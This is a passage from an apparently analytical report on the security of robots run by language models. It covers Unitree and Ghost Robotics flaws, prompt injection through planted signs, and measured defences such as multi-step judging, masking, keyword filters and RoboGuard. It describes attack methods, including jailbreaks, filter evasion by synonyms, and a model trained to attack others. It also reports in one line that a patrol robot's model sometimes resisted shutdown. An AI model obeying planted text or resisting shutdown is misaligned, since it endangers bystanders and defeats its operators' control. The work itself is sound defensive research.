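Unitree robots connect to the company's servers automatically. On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded ten minutes of a G1's outgoing data, reading it before the robot encrypted it. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes to a server abroad without notifying its operator. The reports covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the temperature and force in each joint, the running services and memory use.

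The paper calls the G1 a "trojan horse" for surveillance and argues that the connections violate European privacy law. It also lists the sound, video and mapping data that circulate inside the robot, and software that could stream video to the cloud. The measurements prove that the robot regularly sent undisclosed status reports, but the researchers acknowledge that their inspection was too limited to confirm that sound or video left it.

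The amount of traffic leaves a question open. The paper gives an average of about 1.03 megabits a second to the main server during the recording. Over ten minutes that comes to

1.03 × 600 / 8 ≈ 77 megabytes.

Three status reports total only about 14 kilobytes, thousands of times less than the reported rate implies. Either the rate is wrong, it describes only short bursts, or the robot sent a lot of data that the paper does not describe. One megabit a second is enough for a modest compressed video stream, but software downloads and many other things use as much. A better test would be to record the traffic for several days and compare it with the camera covered and uncovered, or with the microphones in silence and in noise.

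Posch reports that Jordan's robot dog also contacted Chinese servers when its software seemed to detect that nobody was monitoring it. If this is right, it is more suspicious than regular status reports. But Posch does not say what the data contained or how Jordan established the timing, so the article adds little to the evidence about sound and video.

A weakness in the G1's voice service may be a more immediate problem. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the service connects to its server without checking the certificate that proves the server's identity. Someone who controls the network between the robot and the server could pose as the server, and might then read what people say to the robot or send it false control messages without Unitree's involvement.

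Attackers can also use a compromised robot to attack other computers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI hacking agent on the G1 itself, where it mapped the robot's connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's cloud. The cloud rejected the agent's anonymous login, and the researchers stopped before trying the robot's own credentials. Mayoral-Vilches's company develops the agent and sells robot security, so it has an interest in the paper's conclusion that robots need AI-run defences.

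### How Unitree responded

Makris and Finisterre first reported UniPwn to Unitree in May 2025. The discussion made little progress, and in July the company stopped answering, so they went public. Makris had earlier found a backdoor (a hidden way in) in the older Go1, and he described his experiences with Unitree over it as bad. He told IEEE Spectrum that the flaws were either deliberate or sloppy and that both were equally bad. Mayoral-Vilches also said that Unitree had ignored earlier reports and that other manufacturers did the same.

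Unitree's treatment of researchers improved that autumn. When Laflamme wrote on 29 October 2025, its security team answered the next day and reproduced both Go2 flaws within three weeks. On 19 November, Unitree opened a formal channel for reports. Laflamme describes the team as prompt and respectful but badly understaffed. In one serious lapse, a private link to his technical report, which he had given only to Unitree, reached a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory, who posted it publicly, apparently by mistake. Unitree released version 1.1.13 almost four months after the first report.

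The 2026 case went even better. Unitree added the missing check to its cloud service within about two months of hearing about the flaw and paid Laflamme $5,000 on 6 August, before he published. Modern Robotics reports that his rewards totaled $6,700. Paganini writes that Laflamme considered the cooperation close to ideal.

The company has learned to deal with reports of flaws, but that doesn't make its products secure. Researchers who examined robots after UniPwn kept finding the same kinds of mistake, such as command injection and missing checks on the sender. Owners still lack a clear list of which firmware version fixes which flaw, so they can't easily tell whether their own robot is safe.

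### Another maker, and a count of known flaws

Expensive robots can have the same weaknesses. Ghost Robotics, an American company, makes the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog for armed forces and security teams. In October 2025, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reported one critical and two high-severity flaws in the robot. The link between the operator's tablet and the robot was neither encrypted nor authenticated, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2025-41108*, so an attacker could record genuine commands, imitate the tablet and take full control. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-41109* adds that the robot ran ROS 2 without authentication by default, as many research robots do. An intruder who plugged a device into one of its ports could read all its data.

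INCIBE published three more flaws in 2026, under the same title. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a login, view the camera feeds, steer the robot and use its emergency stop. An attacker with a modified app could join a session unnoticed while the real operator was connected. The attacker could also cut the operator off and keep them from regaining control. Modern Robotics included these flaws in its security news for the first week of December, but INCIBE's notice dates from 27 July. The notice reported no solution, though Ghost Robotics may have released one since.

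The makers are hard to rank on security. heise reports that the Congress speakers praised Boston Dynamics for presenting detailed security plans for Spot, while Unitree had put more effort into protecting its own trade secrets than its users. But those plans are not test results, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the security of Unitree's G1 the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists the G1 as having no built-in shared secrets, although their paper describes encryption keys that are the same in every unit.

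The Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacking conference, launched a database on 2 December 2026 to collect published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. The first analysis of the database covered 1,134 entries, of which 255 concerned robots specifically.

| Finding | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby, all entries | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
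| Attackable over a network with no login or user action, robots | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix, robots | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety, robots | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

These shares cover only the flaws that people have found and published. Researchers look more often at cheap robots and at radio and network connections, so flaws in both are probably overrepresented. The safety figure is the group's own judgement, not a count of demonstrated attacks. VicOne, a company that sells protection against the dangers the database describes, helped build it, and according to CTFtime its researchers organise the group's hacking events.

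The difference in repairs is still striking, since 90% of the flaws in AI software had confirmed evidence of a fix. Robots may in fact get fewer repairs, because makers have to update machines in many homes and workplaces, and some faults are in the hardware. But some flaws without a confirmed fix may have been fixed. Unitree, for example, says it has fixed the Go2's phone-app flaw, but Laflamme did not retest it, so the flaw counts as fixed only if the group accepts the maker's word.

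## Defences that change what the model reads or how it treats it

In one series of 5,400 trials, covering all the writing in a robot's camera pictures stopped every hostile note. On a working robot, this would also hide useful signs such as "wet paint" and "road closed". But if the robot follows all the writing it sees, anyone with a marker can steer it. Judging each sign separately works better than either approach, but it takes longer, and the robot still can't tell whether a believable sign is true.

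### Signs a robot should obey

A trust boundary separates inputs that a program accepts as orders from inputs that a stranger may have written. A road sign fits on neither side, because the robot should often obey it even though a stranger wrote it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* calls this problem trust boundary confusion.

The paper therefore classifies a sign by what happens if the robot follows it. A sign telling a car to turn right is useful if it leads the car round a roadblock, but misleading if it advertises a car park the owner doesn't want or leads the car off a cliff.

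The researchers showed both kinds of mistake on a small robot arm run by GPT-4o. In one trial, a user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and the model planned the move despite a handwritten note warning that the paint was still wet. In the other, a nearby artwork included words about stopping and looking around, which the model treated as a warning, so it refused a harmless request. Changing how much the model trusts signs would have fixed one mistake but made the other more likely.

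The models mostly struggle to decide what to do with the words they see. Most of the seven models in the study detected text laid over a picture more than 80% of the time, but they often left it out of their plans. In one test, GPT-5 never followed misleading text, which would have earned it a perfect score if only attacks were measured, but it followed useful text in only 3.7% of cases.

### Reading, judging and acting in separate steps

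One defence uses three model calls. The first lists everything in the picture that might be an instruction or a warning, without deciding what to do about it. The second receives that list, the owner's order and some rules for the setting, and labels the text useful or misleading. The third makes the plan, and must ignore misleading text and follow the owner's order, but follows useful text instead of the order.

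On the robot arm, this produced an alert about the wet paint and let the arm finish its task beside the artwork. The table shows how often each model followed the text in a larger test.

| Model | Misleading text, unprotected | Misleading text, three steps | Useful text, unprotected | Useful text, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
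| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

These figures probably come from photo editing, where the useful text was a copyright notice or a request to leave the picture alone. The paper doesn't say so directly, but the judging step's accuracy scores are all multiples of 0.4%, which fits the 250 photo-editing cases and not the 100 household robot cases. Across both settings, the models followed misleading text in an average of 2.46% of cases with the method. The evidence for robots is therefore encouraging, but there is less of it than the table seems to show.

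Most models needed both the reading and the judging step. With the reading step alone, six of the seven models followed misleading text more often than with no defence. Gemini's rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0% and Claude's from 11.5% to 29.1%, although the paper's text describes this step as suppressing such behaviour. Copying a sign's words into the prompt probably gives them more influence. With the judging step alone, Gemini and Claude ignored almost all useful text.

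The researchers also tried a plain filter on GPT-4o that flagged any writing in a picture as an attack and removed it. It blocked all the text, both misleading and useful, with all seven wordings. With the three-step method, GPT-4o followed misleading text in 0.7% to 5.3% of cases and useful text in 81% to 100%. The 81% came from signs that included a false claim that the task was already finished. Once the first step copies such a claim into text, the claim can influence the later steps much as a typed attack would.

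Three calls also take longer than one. If each took 5.4 seconds, as GPT-5.1's answers did in GTA, all three would take about 16 seconds, and a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would walk eight metres in that time. The robot could make the extra calls only when it detects writing, and stand still until they finish. The Alpine hiking robot already paused at signs.

The judging step can assess whether a sign makes sense, but it often can't tell whether the sign is true. In a drone test, the method rejected a sign that said a roof was safe, because people were visibly standing on the roof. A false warning about a wet floor is harder to catch, since a clean floor and a slightly wet one may look the same. In the warehouse, an intruder could use such a warning to keep the patrol dog out of an aisle.

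The method was much weaker against computed noise covering the whole picture. It reduced the success rate of misleading noise on Qwen from 85–94% to 34–56%, while ordinary JPEG compression reduced it to 3–8%. The Go2's camera sends JPEG pictures, so the robot may already have some of this protection. But compression doesn't help against a printed notice, because the letters remain readable.

### Three cheaper defences

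Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simpler defences on the fruit-sorting pictures and hostile notes from their attack trials. The simplest was a standing instruction to ignore any writing in the scene and follow only the operator. The second was a check in which the same model received the picture, the command and the proposed plan in a separate call, and corrected the plan if it departed from the command. The third was masking, in which a program found the writing and covered it with a solid colour before the model received the picture.

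| Model | No defence | Standing instruction | Second check | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are attack success rates. The researchers calculate a defence's effectiveness as

1 − (success rate with the defence / success rate without it).

The standing instruction removed 75.3% of successful attacks on GPT-4o, 98.9% on Gemini and all of them on Qwen. The second check removed 85.0% on GPT-4o, 90.2% on Gemini and all of them on Qwen.

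Even with the standing instruction, GPT-4o obeyed two of the twenty notes every time when the operator's command explained the whole sorting rule. One was a false technical notice and the other was a bare prohibition. These two notes under that one command made up about half of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o. An attacker who found either note would face almost no defence when the operator gave that command.

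Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that the instruction helped Gemini more because such an instruction may reinforce a model that already reasons about text in the scene and do less for one that tends to overlook it. When Gemini resisted a note, it explicitly rejected the note in 29.6% of cases, compared with 11.2% for GPT-4o, which usually didn't mention the note at all. The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

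The second check is not fully independent, because the checking model sees the same hostile note. Most of the check's failures involved notes that posed as official messages. For a simple sorting task, an owner could hide the note from the checker by giving it only the command and the plan, but it would then also miss a real obstacle in the picture.

Using both defences together would probably help. If they failed independently, attacks on GPT-4o would succeed about 1% of the time (6.7% × 4.1% / 27.0%). The actual rate may be higher because both defences had trouble with official-looking notes when the operator gave the detailed command, so a note that gets past one is more likely to get past the other.

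Masking looks best in the results table, but the test conditions favoured it because each note lay in the same place on a tabletop under a fixed camera. A text detector on a walking robot would have to find slanted and blurred letters, and any words it missed would still reach the driving model.

None of the three defences made the models less successful at sorting fruit into coloured baskets, but that task requires no reading. The researchers acknowledge that a robot with these defences might do worse if it had to identify warehouse shelves, kitchen packages or medicines by their labels. Masking the label on a medicine bottle could be more dangerous than letting the robot read a hostile note.

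A compromise is to cover only suspicious writing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Devil in the Lens* for smart glasses, which can't ignore every sign because they might be helping a blind person find an exit. Their program reads the text in the picture, scores how risky each piece is and hides only the high-risk parts. A second defence looks for unusual changes that planted text causes inside the image-processing part of the model, and weakens them. They report that both defences reduced attacks while keeping the glasses useful. Still, it would be hard to hide an ordinary-looking false direction sign this way without also hiding real ones.

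### A filter that looks for suspicious wording

In his RIPA experiments, Dorzhiev tested a filter that inspects text and transcribed speech before they reach the driving model. The filter blocked every attempt using the three hostile wordings, which had succeeded 83.5% of the time without it, averaged over five models.

The filter has two stages. The first applies fixed rules that look for certain words, imitations of system messages, and any text that names both of the robot's destinations. It immediately blocks text that names both destinations. If text triggers any other rule, the second stage uses a small language model to classify it as safe or unsafe. Text that triggers no rule goes straight to the driving model.

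Dorzhiev then disguised hostile orders in 19 ways and tried each 30 times. In 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%), the order passed the filter and the robot obeyed it. The rules in the first stage had classed every one of those orders as clean, so none reached the language model in the second stage, which might have recognised some of them as hostile.

An attacker who knows the filter would do much better than 10.2%, because two disguises produced all the successes. One replaced the listed words with synonyms and worked in all 30 trials, while the other broke up the spelling and worked in 28. Three more disguises passed the filter, but the driving model didn't carry out the hidden order. The filter therefore missed five of the 19 disguises, and a different driving model might have carried out the order in more of those five.

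Sending all text to the second stage would close this gap but require an extra model call for every message. It would also rely heavily on Llama 3 8B, the small model that does the checking, which obeyed two of the three undisguised attacks when it was the driving model. Dorzhiev proposes adding a stage that compares the meaning of each message with known attacks, but he has not tested it. A list of English words would also work poorly on other languages. Burbano and colleagues used signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English to make a driving model turn left.

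Dorzhiev reports no false alarms in 20 harmless commands, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the filter wrongly blocks a share p of harmless commands, the chance of 20 in a row getting through is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

Given his result, the true false-alarm rate could therefore still be almost 14%. At that rate, a robot that received 50 commands a day would wrongly reject about seven. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a test would need about 300 harmless commands without a false alarm.

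All 20 commands named a single destination, so none could trigger the rule against naming two. The filter would block an ordinary request to carry a box from one zone to the other, because it names both. Removing the rule would allow such requests but weaken the filter considerably, since the rule stopped 11 of the 19 disguised orders.

### Training models to resist planted instructions

Model makers also try to make the model itself resist attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI model trained to attack other models. Training rewarded GPT-Red when an attack worked, and rewarded the models it attacked when they resisted and finished their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

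In 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1, the model that drove the Go2 in GTA. Human testers found one in 13%. GPT-Red also practised on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then made the real machine offer an expensive item for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. An attacker who knew which model a robot used could prepare for it in the same way.

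After training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the hostile text comes from the user. A planted sign is more like an indirect attack, in which the text is in material the model reads while working. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time against the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol had the highest rate, about 75 times its rate for direct attacks, although the two sets of attacks may differ in other ways.

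Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes tests closer to a robot's situation, because the model can encounter hostile text in screenshots. The table gives results with and without extra safeguards, which check incoming material for planted instructions. In the browser test, the safeguards also block dangerous actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no extra safeguards |
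|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 |
| Writing code, strongest attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 |

The last column matters if an attacker can keep trying. Only two of the 2,800 attempts in the computer-control test worked, but they were in different scenarios, so 200 attempts per scenario were enough to succeed in one scenario out of seven. A person could try many signs on a robot that passes every night, though each attempt would increase the chance of someone noticing.

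The high attack success rate in the coding test comes entirely from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers instead of Fable 5.1 when a safety filter flags a request as a possible cyberattack. No attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A robot's owner would therefore need to know about any model that might take over, as well as the one named in the contract.

Low rates also depend on which attacks the testers tried. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September results, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the model's rate was 4.8%. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

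Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's tests cover robots. OpenAI describes attacks in files, web pages, emails and the output of other programs, and Anthropic's tests cover coding, software tools, computer screens and browsers. Planted text may be harder to read from a moving robot than in a screenshot. But Anthropic's safeguards are part of its own products, and a robot connected directly to the model might not have them. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.6, still obeyed writing on a tablet while controlling a simulated robot.

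Training of this kind could also make a model more likely to ignore useful signs. A model reading a web page should almost never take orders from it, so training it to ignore such orders does little harm. On a road, the same training could make a model drive past a closure sign. OpenAI checked that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not refuse legitimate requests more often, but the tests it describes don't measure whether the model still heeds genuine warnings in its surroundings.

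### Proving who wrote a sign

Another approach is to have the robot obey only instructions from people it can identify. Burbano and colleagues argue that this works only where the owner can list everyone the robot should trust. A smart speaker, for example, can accept commands only from members of one household. But a robot on a public street or in a disaster zone may have to obey people nobody could have listed, such as a road worker holding up a stop sign. Burbano and colleagues also reject hiding all writing from the robot, because people use these models to cope with unexpected situations. They conclude that the robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task.

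This is convincing for streets and hiking trails. The Alpine robot had to respond to signs written by people its owners had never met, so a list of trusted people would not have helped.

Homes are easier, as the smart-speaker example suggests. Residents can give orders through an app or by voice, and few need a robot dog to take orders from a piece of paper. The robot could treat all writing as information, using a label to identify what is in a bottle but never obeying a written instruction to go into another room. This would stop many attacks, but a visitor could still put a false label on the bottle.

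A warehouse owner controls the walls and could add a digitally signed code to each official sign. The robot's software would check the code before letting the sign change the route. The signed data would have to include the sign's location, or an intruder could photograph a genuine sign and put up a copy elsewhere. The scheme would also need a way to handle legitimate signs without codes, such as a warning a cleaner puts beside a fresh spill. Burbano and colleagues didn't test such a scheme.

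One option is to let an unsigned warning make the robot stop and call a person, but never make it go anywhere. An intruder could still halt the patrol dog with a fake spill warning, but the night manager would get a message with a picture of the sign.

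## Safety limits enforced outside the model

A robot's owner can prepare for attackers sometimes fooling the driving model by limiting the harm its commands can do. Separate software or hardware enforces these limits, whatever the model has read or heard. In one series of tests, this kind of check cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 92.3% to 2.3%. It did much worse in other researchers' tests on household tasks, and it can approve a dangerous order if its sensor data is false.

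### The missing check

In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) traced how three attacks could pass through a robot run by a language model. In their design, a nearby computer collects the user's request and the camera data, sends them to a model in the cloud, and turns the model's plan into commands. The attacks were a hostile request from a user, a sign in front of a camera, and a poisoned answer from an outside service that the model consulted.

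All three attacks succeed when the plan becomes motion. The program that sends the commands checks the plan's format, but not whether its speeds and destinations are safe. Only the model's training could then prevent a harmful plan, and the attacks are designed to defeat that training. Checking speeds and destinations before sending the commands would help against all three attacks, even if the source of the hostile text were unknown.

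The researchers analysed one design without testing a robot, so their work doesn't show how many real robots lack the check. The dog in Project Fetch lacked the check when it ran at a table full of people.

A runtime guard is a separate program that checks each command before the robot carries it out. Robot engineers already use such programs with other controllers they can't fully trust. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes guards that predict whether an action would break a safety limit and, if so, change the action or hand control to a simpler, verified controller.

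### Limits on actions, speed and area

The simplest limit is a short list of permitted actions. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), the program steering a simulated Go2 could only move it forward or backward, or turn it left or right. Other software capped the speed and ended each move after half a second. With a cap of 1 metre per second, one bad command could move the robot half a metre at most.

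Ending each move automatically also helps if the robot loses its connection. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that a robot whose wireless link is jammed might repeat its last action indefinitely. If every command expires after half a second, the robot stops instead.

Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, put limits like these between four language models and several robots, including a Go2. Their software blocks any robot function not on an approved list and any speed above a set maximum. On a wheeled robot, the models could set speeds, choose destinations and read sensors, but not change the robot's settings.

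The researchers then asked the models to do things such as go as fast as possible or ignore the safety rules. Of 50 such requests on the Go2, 12% led to at least one blocked command with GPT-5.2, 16% with Claude Opus 4.6, 34% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48% with Llama 4 Maverick.

The researchers identified forbidden commands by checking which ones the software had blocked, so it is true almost by definition that the software blocked them all. These figures would not include a harmful command that stayed within the limits. The differences between models are more informative. An owner who switches models could get one that attempts forbidden commands four times as often, but the limits would stay the same.

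Some models kept sending the same blocked command, and the software had no automatic way to end the loop. A robot on patrol should probably stop and call a person after a few rejected commands.

An area limit rejects destinations outside a marked part of the map. If the owner of the warehouse dog confined it to the aisles on its route, a notice could not send it to another part of the building, but could still send it to the wrong one of those aisles.

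These limits might not have prevented the accident in Project Fetch. The dog walked at 1 metre per second, a reasonable maximum, for five seconds, but it had less than five metres of free space. To prevent this, the robot has to compare its movement with the space ahead.

### Stopping distance

A robot needs a certain distance to stop after an obstacle appears:

d = v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the time before it starts braking, and a is its braking rate. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, a local check that takes 0.1 seconds gives 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres. If the robot waits three seconds for the driving model, it needs 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 metres.

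| Speed | Local check, 0.1 s | Waiting for the model, 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.11 m | 1.56 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.35 m | 3.25 m |
| 3.7 m/s, the Go2's rated speed | 3.79 m | 14.52 m |

The first part of the formula is the blind distance, which a faster check shortens. The second part grows with the square of the speed, so at full speed the robot needs almost four metres to stop even with a fast check. A robot therefore needs both a speed limit and a local obstacle check. The braking rate here is an assumption, and the real rate could be much lower on a wet floor.

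Cardenas and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the model's role, and leave collision avoidance during the walk to the robot's other software. Their models took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per turn on average, while avoiding obstacles requires a response within 0.1 seconds. Their software has an optional lidar guard that blocks forward motion when an obstacle is within 0.35 metres. With that margin, the robot in the example above, moving at 1 metre per second, would stop just as it touched the obstacle, so an owner should set a larger one.

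The model must also be unable to switch off obstacle avoidance, so an owner should leave the Go2's command for disabling it off the approved list.

### A stop control the model cannot reach

Cardenas and colleagues also included an emergency stop that works whatever the model is doing. If a spoken "stop" goes through the model, the model may not obey it. In Palisade Research's robot-dog patrol, the model sometimes resisted being shut down.

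The stop should also work when the network fails. For example, a hand-held device could send the robot a regular signal, and the robot would stop if it no longer received the signal. Jamming would then halt the robot instead of leaving it out of control, although anyone with a jammer could do this.

Legs make a robot harder to stop safely because it has to keep its balance. Cutting power to its motors could make it collapse, or tumble if it is on stairs. An ordinary stop command should therefore make the locomotion controller halt the robot and keep it standing, or lower it to the ground. A separate power switch is still useful if an intruder has taken over the controller.

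### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Speed and distance limits can't detect that a robot is fetching a weapon. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which checks what a plan would do. Some of its developers had previously created the RoboPAIR jailbreak.

The robot's owner writes general rules, such as not to harm anyone. While the robot works, a second language model receives those rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map of the rooms, objects and people the robot has found. This model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't influence it directly. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies to the robot's surroundings and writes specific constraints.

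The constraints are in linear temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about the order of events. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, present it as a way to specify a robot's behaviour over time. If the map shows a worker in aisle 3, for example, the constraint might be

G ¬goto(aisle 3),

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". RoboGuard requires the plan to satisfy all the constraints together:

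φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ,

where each φᵢ comes from one of the owner's rules and ∧ means "and". An ordinary program then goes through the plan one action at a time and rejects it if it breaks a constraint. In the example, it would reject any plan that included a trip to aisle 3, however harmless the user had made that trip sound.

Ravichandran and colleagues proved that this program always enforces the constraints it receives, but their proof doesn't guarantee that the language model wrote the right constraints.

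### RoboGuard's results

The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including hitting a person, secretly watching someone and blocking an emergency exit. They worded each in ten ways and tried each wording in three simulated settings, which gave 210 trials per attack. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the constraints.

| Attack | No guard | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
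| Request presented as fiction | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, told whether the guard rejected each plan | Not tested | 2.5% |
| The same, and shown the guard's map | Not tested | 2.9% |
| The same, and shown the guard's constraints and reasoning | Not tested | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, shown all of this | Not tested | 5.2% |

Attackers who could see everything inside RoboGuard succeeded about twice as often, but their success rate was still low. They had only five rounds to improve each request, so an attacker with more rounds might do better. RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks in the main tests.

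On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when the guard was off and none when it was on. Because there were only 35 trials, the true success rate with the guard on could still be about 8%.

One of the real-world trials shows how much RoboGuard depends on the robot's map. The researchers ordered the robot to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. It blocked the collision once the robot had found someone and added them to the map. If the robot had failed to recognise the person, RoboGuard would have had no basis for blocking the collision.

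RoboGuard also checks plans, not the movements that follow, so the robot still needs a local obstacle check. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that RoboGuard doesn't monitor the robot while it carries out a plan or help it recover when something goes wrong.

### Results from other researchers

In October 2026, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) compared six guards in a simulated home. It tested them with 300 safe requests and 300 unsafe ones, such as requests that would start a fire, and applied five kinds of jailbreak to the unsafe requests. GPT-4o wrote the agent's plans.

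| Guard | How it checks | Attacks that caused harm | Guard's time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules before each action | 35.6% | 0.00 s |
| RoboGuard | Constraints on the plan | 23.9% | 7.59 s |
| EMBGuard | A trained model reads the request | 19.7% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | Several models debate the request | 13.4% | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | A model checks each action | 5.8% | 22.81 s |

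RoboSafe looks best in this table, but it blocked 91% of the safe requests. AgentSpec blocked only 3.4% of them but prevented much less harm. With any of these guards, an owner who wants a useful robot has to accept some risk.

RoboGuard halved the harm in these tests, a much smaller improvement than in its original tests. The new tests involved household hazards, while the original ones mostly involved where a wheeled robot should go. *RoboJailBench* (2026) reports that RoboGuard depends on prewritten rules and a map of the surroundings, and describes difficulties in using it in new settings. These limitations could explain the smaller improvement.

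Wang and colleagues also report that RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of attacks. But harm fell by 24 percentage points, more than interventions in the other 18% could explain. The researchers may have counted some attacks as missed in which RoboGuard rejected the first plan and then accepted a safer one.

The guard EMBGuard let through 33% of attacks when it checked only the written request, and 64% when it also received the camera picture. The researchers suggest that ordinary household scenery distracted it from the danger in the request. A guard that receives the picture could also read a planted sign.

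### RuleGraph

RuleGraph, a newer guard from October 2026, is meant to catch mistakes that RoboGuard lets through. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) found that every harmful plan RoboGuard accepted in its tests got through because of a badly written constraint. In one case, a request included leaving an oven on with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote a constraint against switching the oven off, so the guard enforced leaving it on.

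RuleGraph divides a request into parts and discards the harmful ones. A language model then writes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, and a second model checks each plan against its rule. The system combines the plans step by step, rechecking each time, until one plan satisfies every rule.

| Test, with GPT-4o | RoboGuard | RuleGraph |
|---|---|---|
| 70 harmful requests, successful attacks | 5.7% | 0% |
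| The same, with the attacker shown the guard's decisions | 10.0% | 0% |
| 97 longer requests, successful attacks | 9.3% | 0% |
| The same 97, handled correctly | 16.5% | 83.5% |

Most of the longer requests mixed safe and harmful parts, and the robot had to do only the safe parts. RoboGuard wasn't designed for this, so the last row makes it look weaker on ordinary requests than it is. RuleGraph also completed all 40 entirely safe requests.

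A true success rate of about 4% could still produce zero successes in 70 trials. Unlike RoboGuard's constraint-writing model, RuleGraph's checkers receive the user's request, so a request that misled all of them could get through, although none did in these tests. RuleGraph makes many model calls for each plan and can repeat planning and checking up to seven times at each stage. It may suit a robot that plans before it moves, but it is too slow for steering.

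### Harm made of permitted moves

A robot can do harm without breaking any limit on speed, distance or area. It can follow a worker at a safe distance and film her, or stop in front of a fire door. A lidar guard would allow both. RoboGuard's tests included similar behaviour, so a guard can catch it if someone has written a suitable rule.

A safety rule has to be precise. A rule in linear temporal logic that the robot must eventually leave a doorway doesn't limit how long it may stay, because the language describes the order of events but not their timing. Signal temporal logic, which Tumova and colleagues also discuss, can include time limits.

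A robot can also do the wrong job safely. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that reads a sign and takes a package to Room 103 instead of Room 101. The route is safe, so a safety check allows it.

One proposed remedy is a digitally signed mission. Before the robot starts, the operator approves a list of permitted actions, objects, places and limits, valid for one robot and a limited time. A program compares every action with that list. Text seen by the camera can influence the model's plan, but that text can't change the mission because it has no valid signature.

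In 240 trials, the researchers attacked two models with hostile text presented as if it came from signs, speech or notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The program blocked all 109 proposals. In a separate test, a safety check alone allowed all 11 unauthorised actions, but the researchers had chosen those actions because they were physically safe.

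These are early results from tests that used neither a physical robot nor a simulated one. The program accepted all seven legitimate actions in the separate test, but with so few actions, the true rate of wrongful rejections could be as high as 35%. The program can enforce only what the mission specifies. In an early test, the researchers forgot to require a low battery before the robot could return to its base, so the program let an attack send it back.

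A signed mission would suit the warehouse dog, whose owner knows the route in advance, better than a hiking robot that has to respond to genuine warning signs.

### False sensor data

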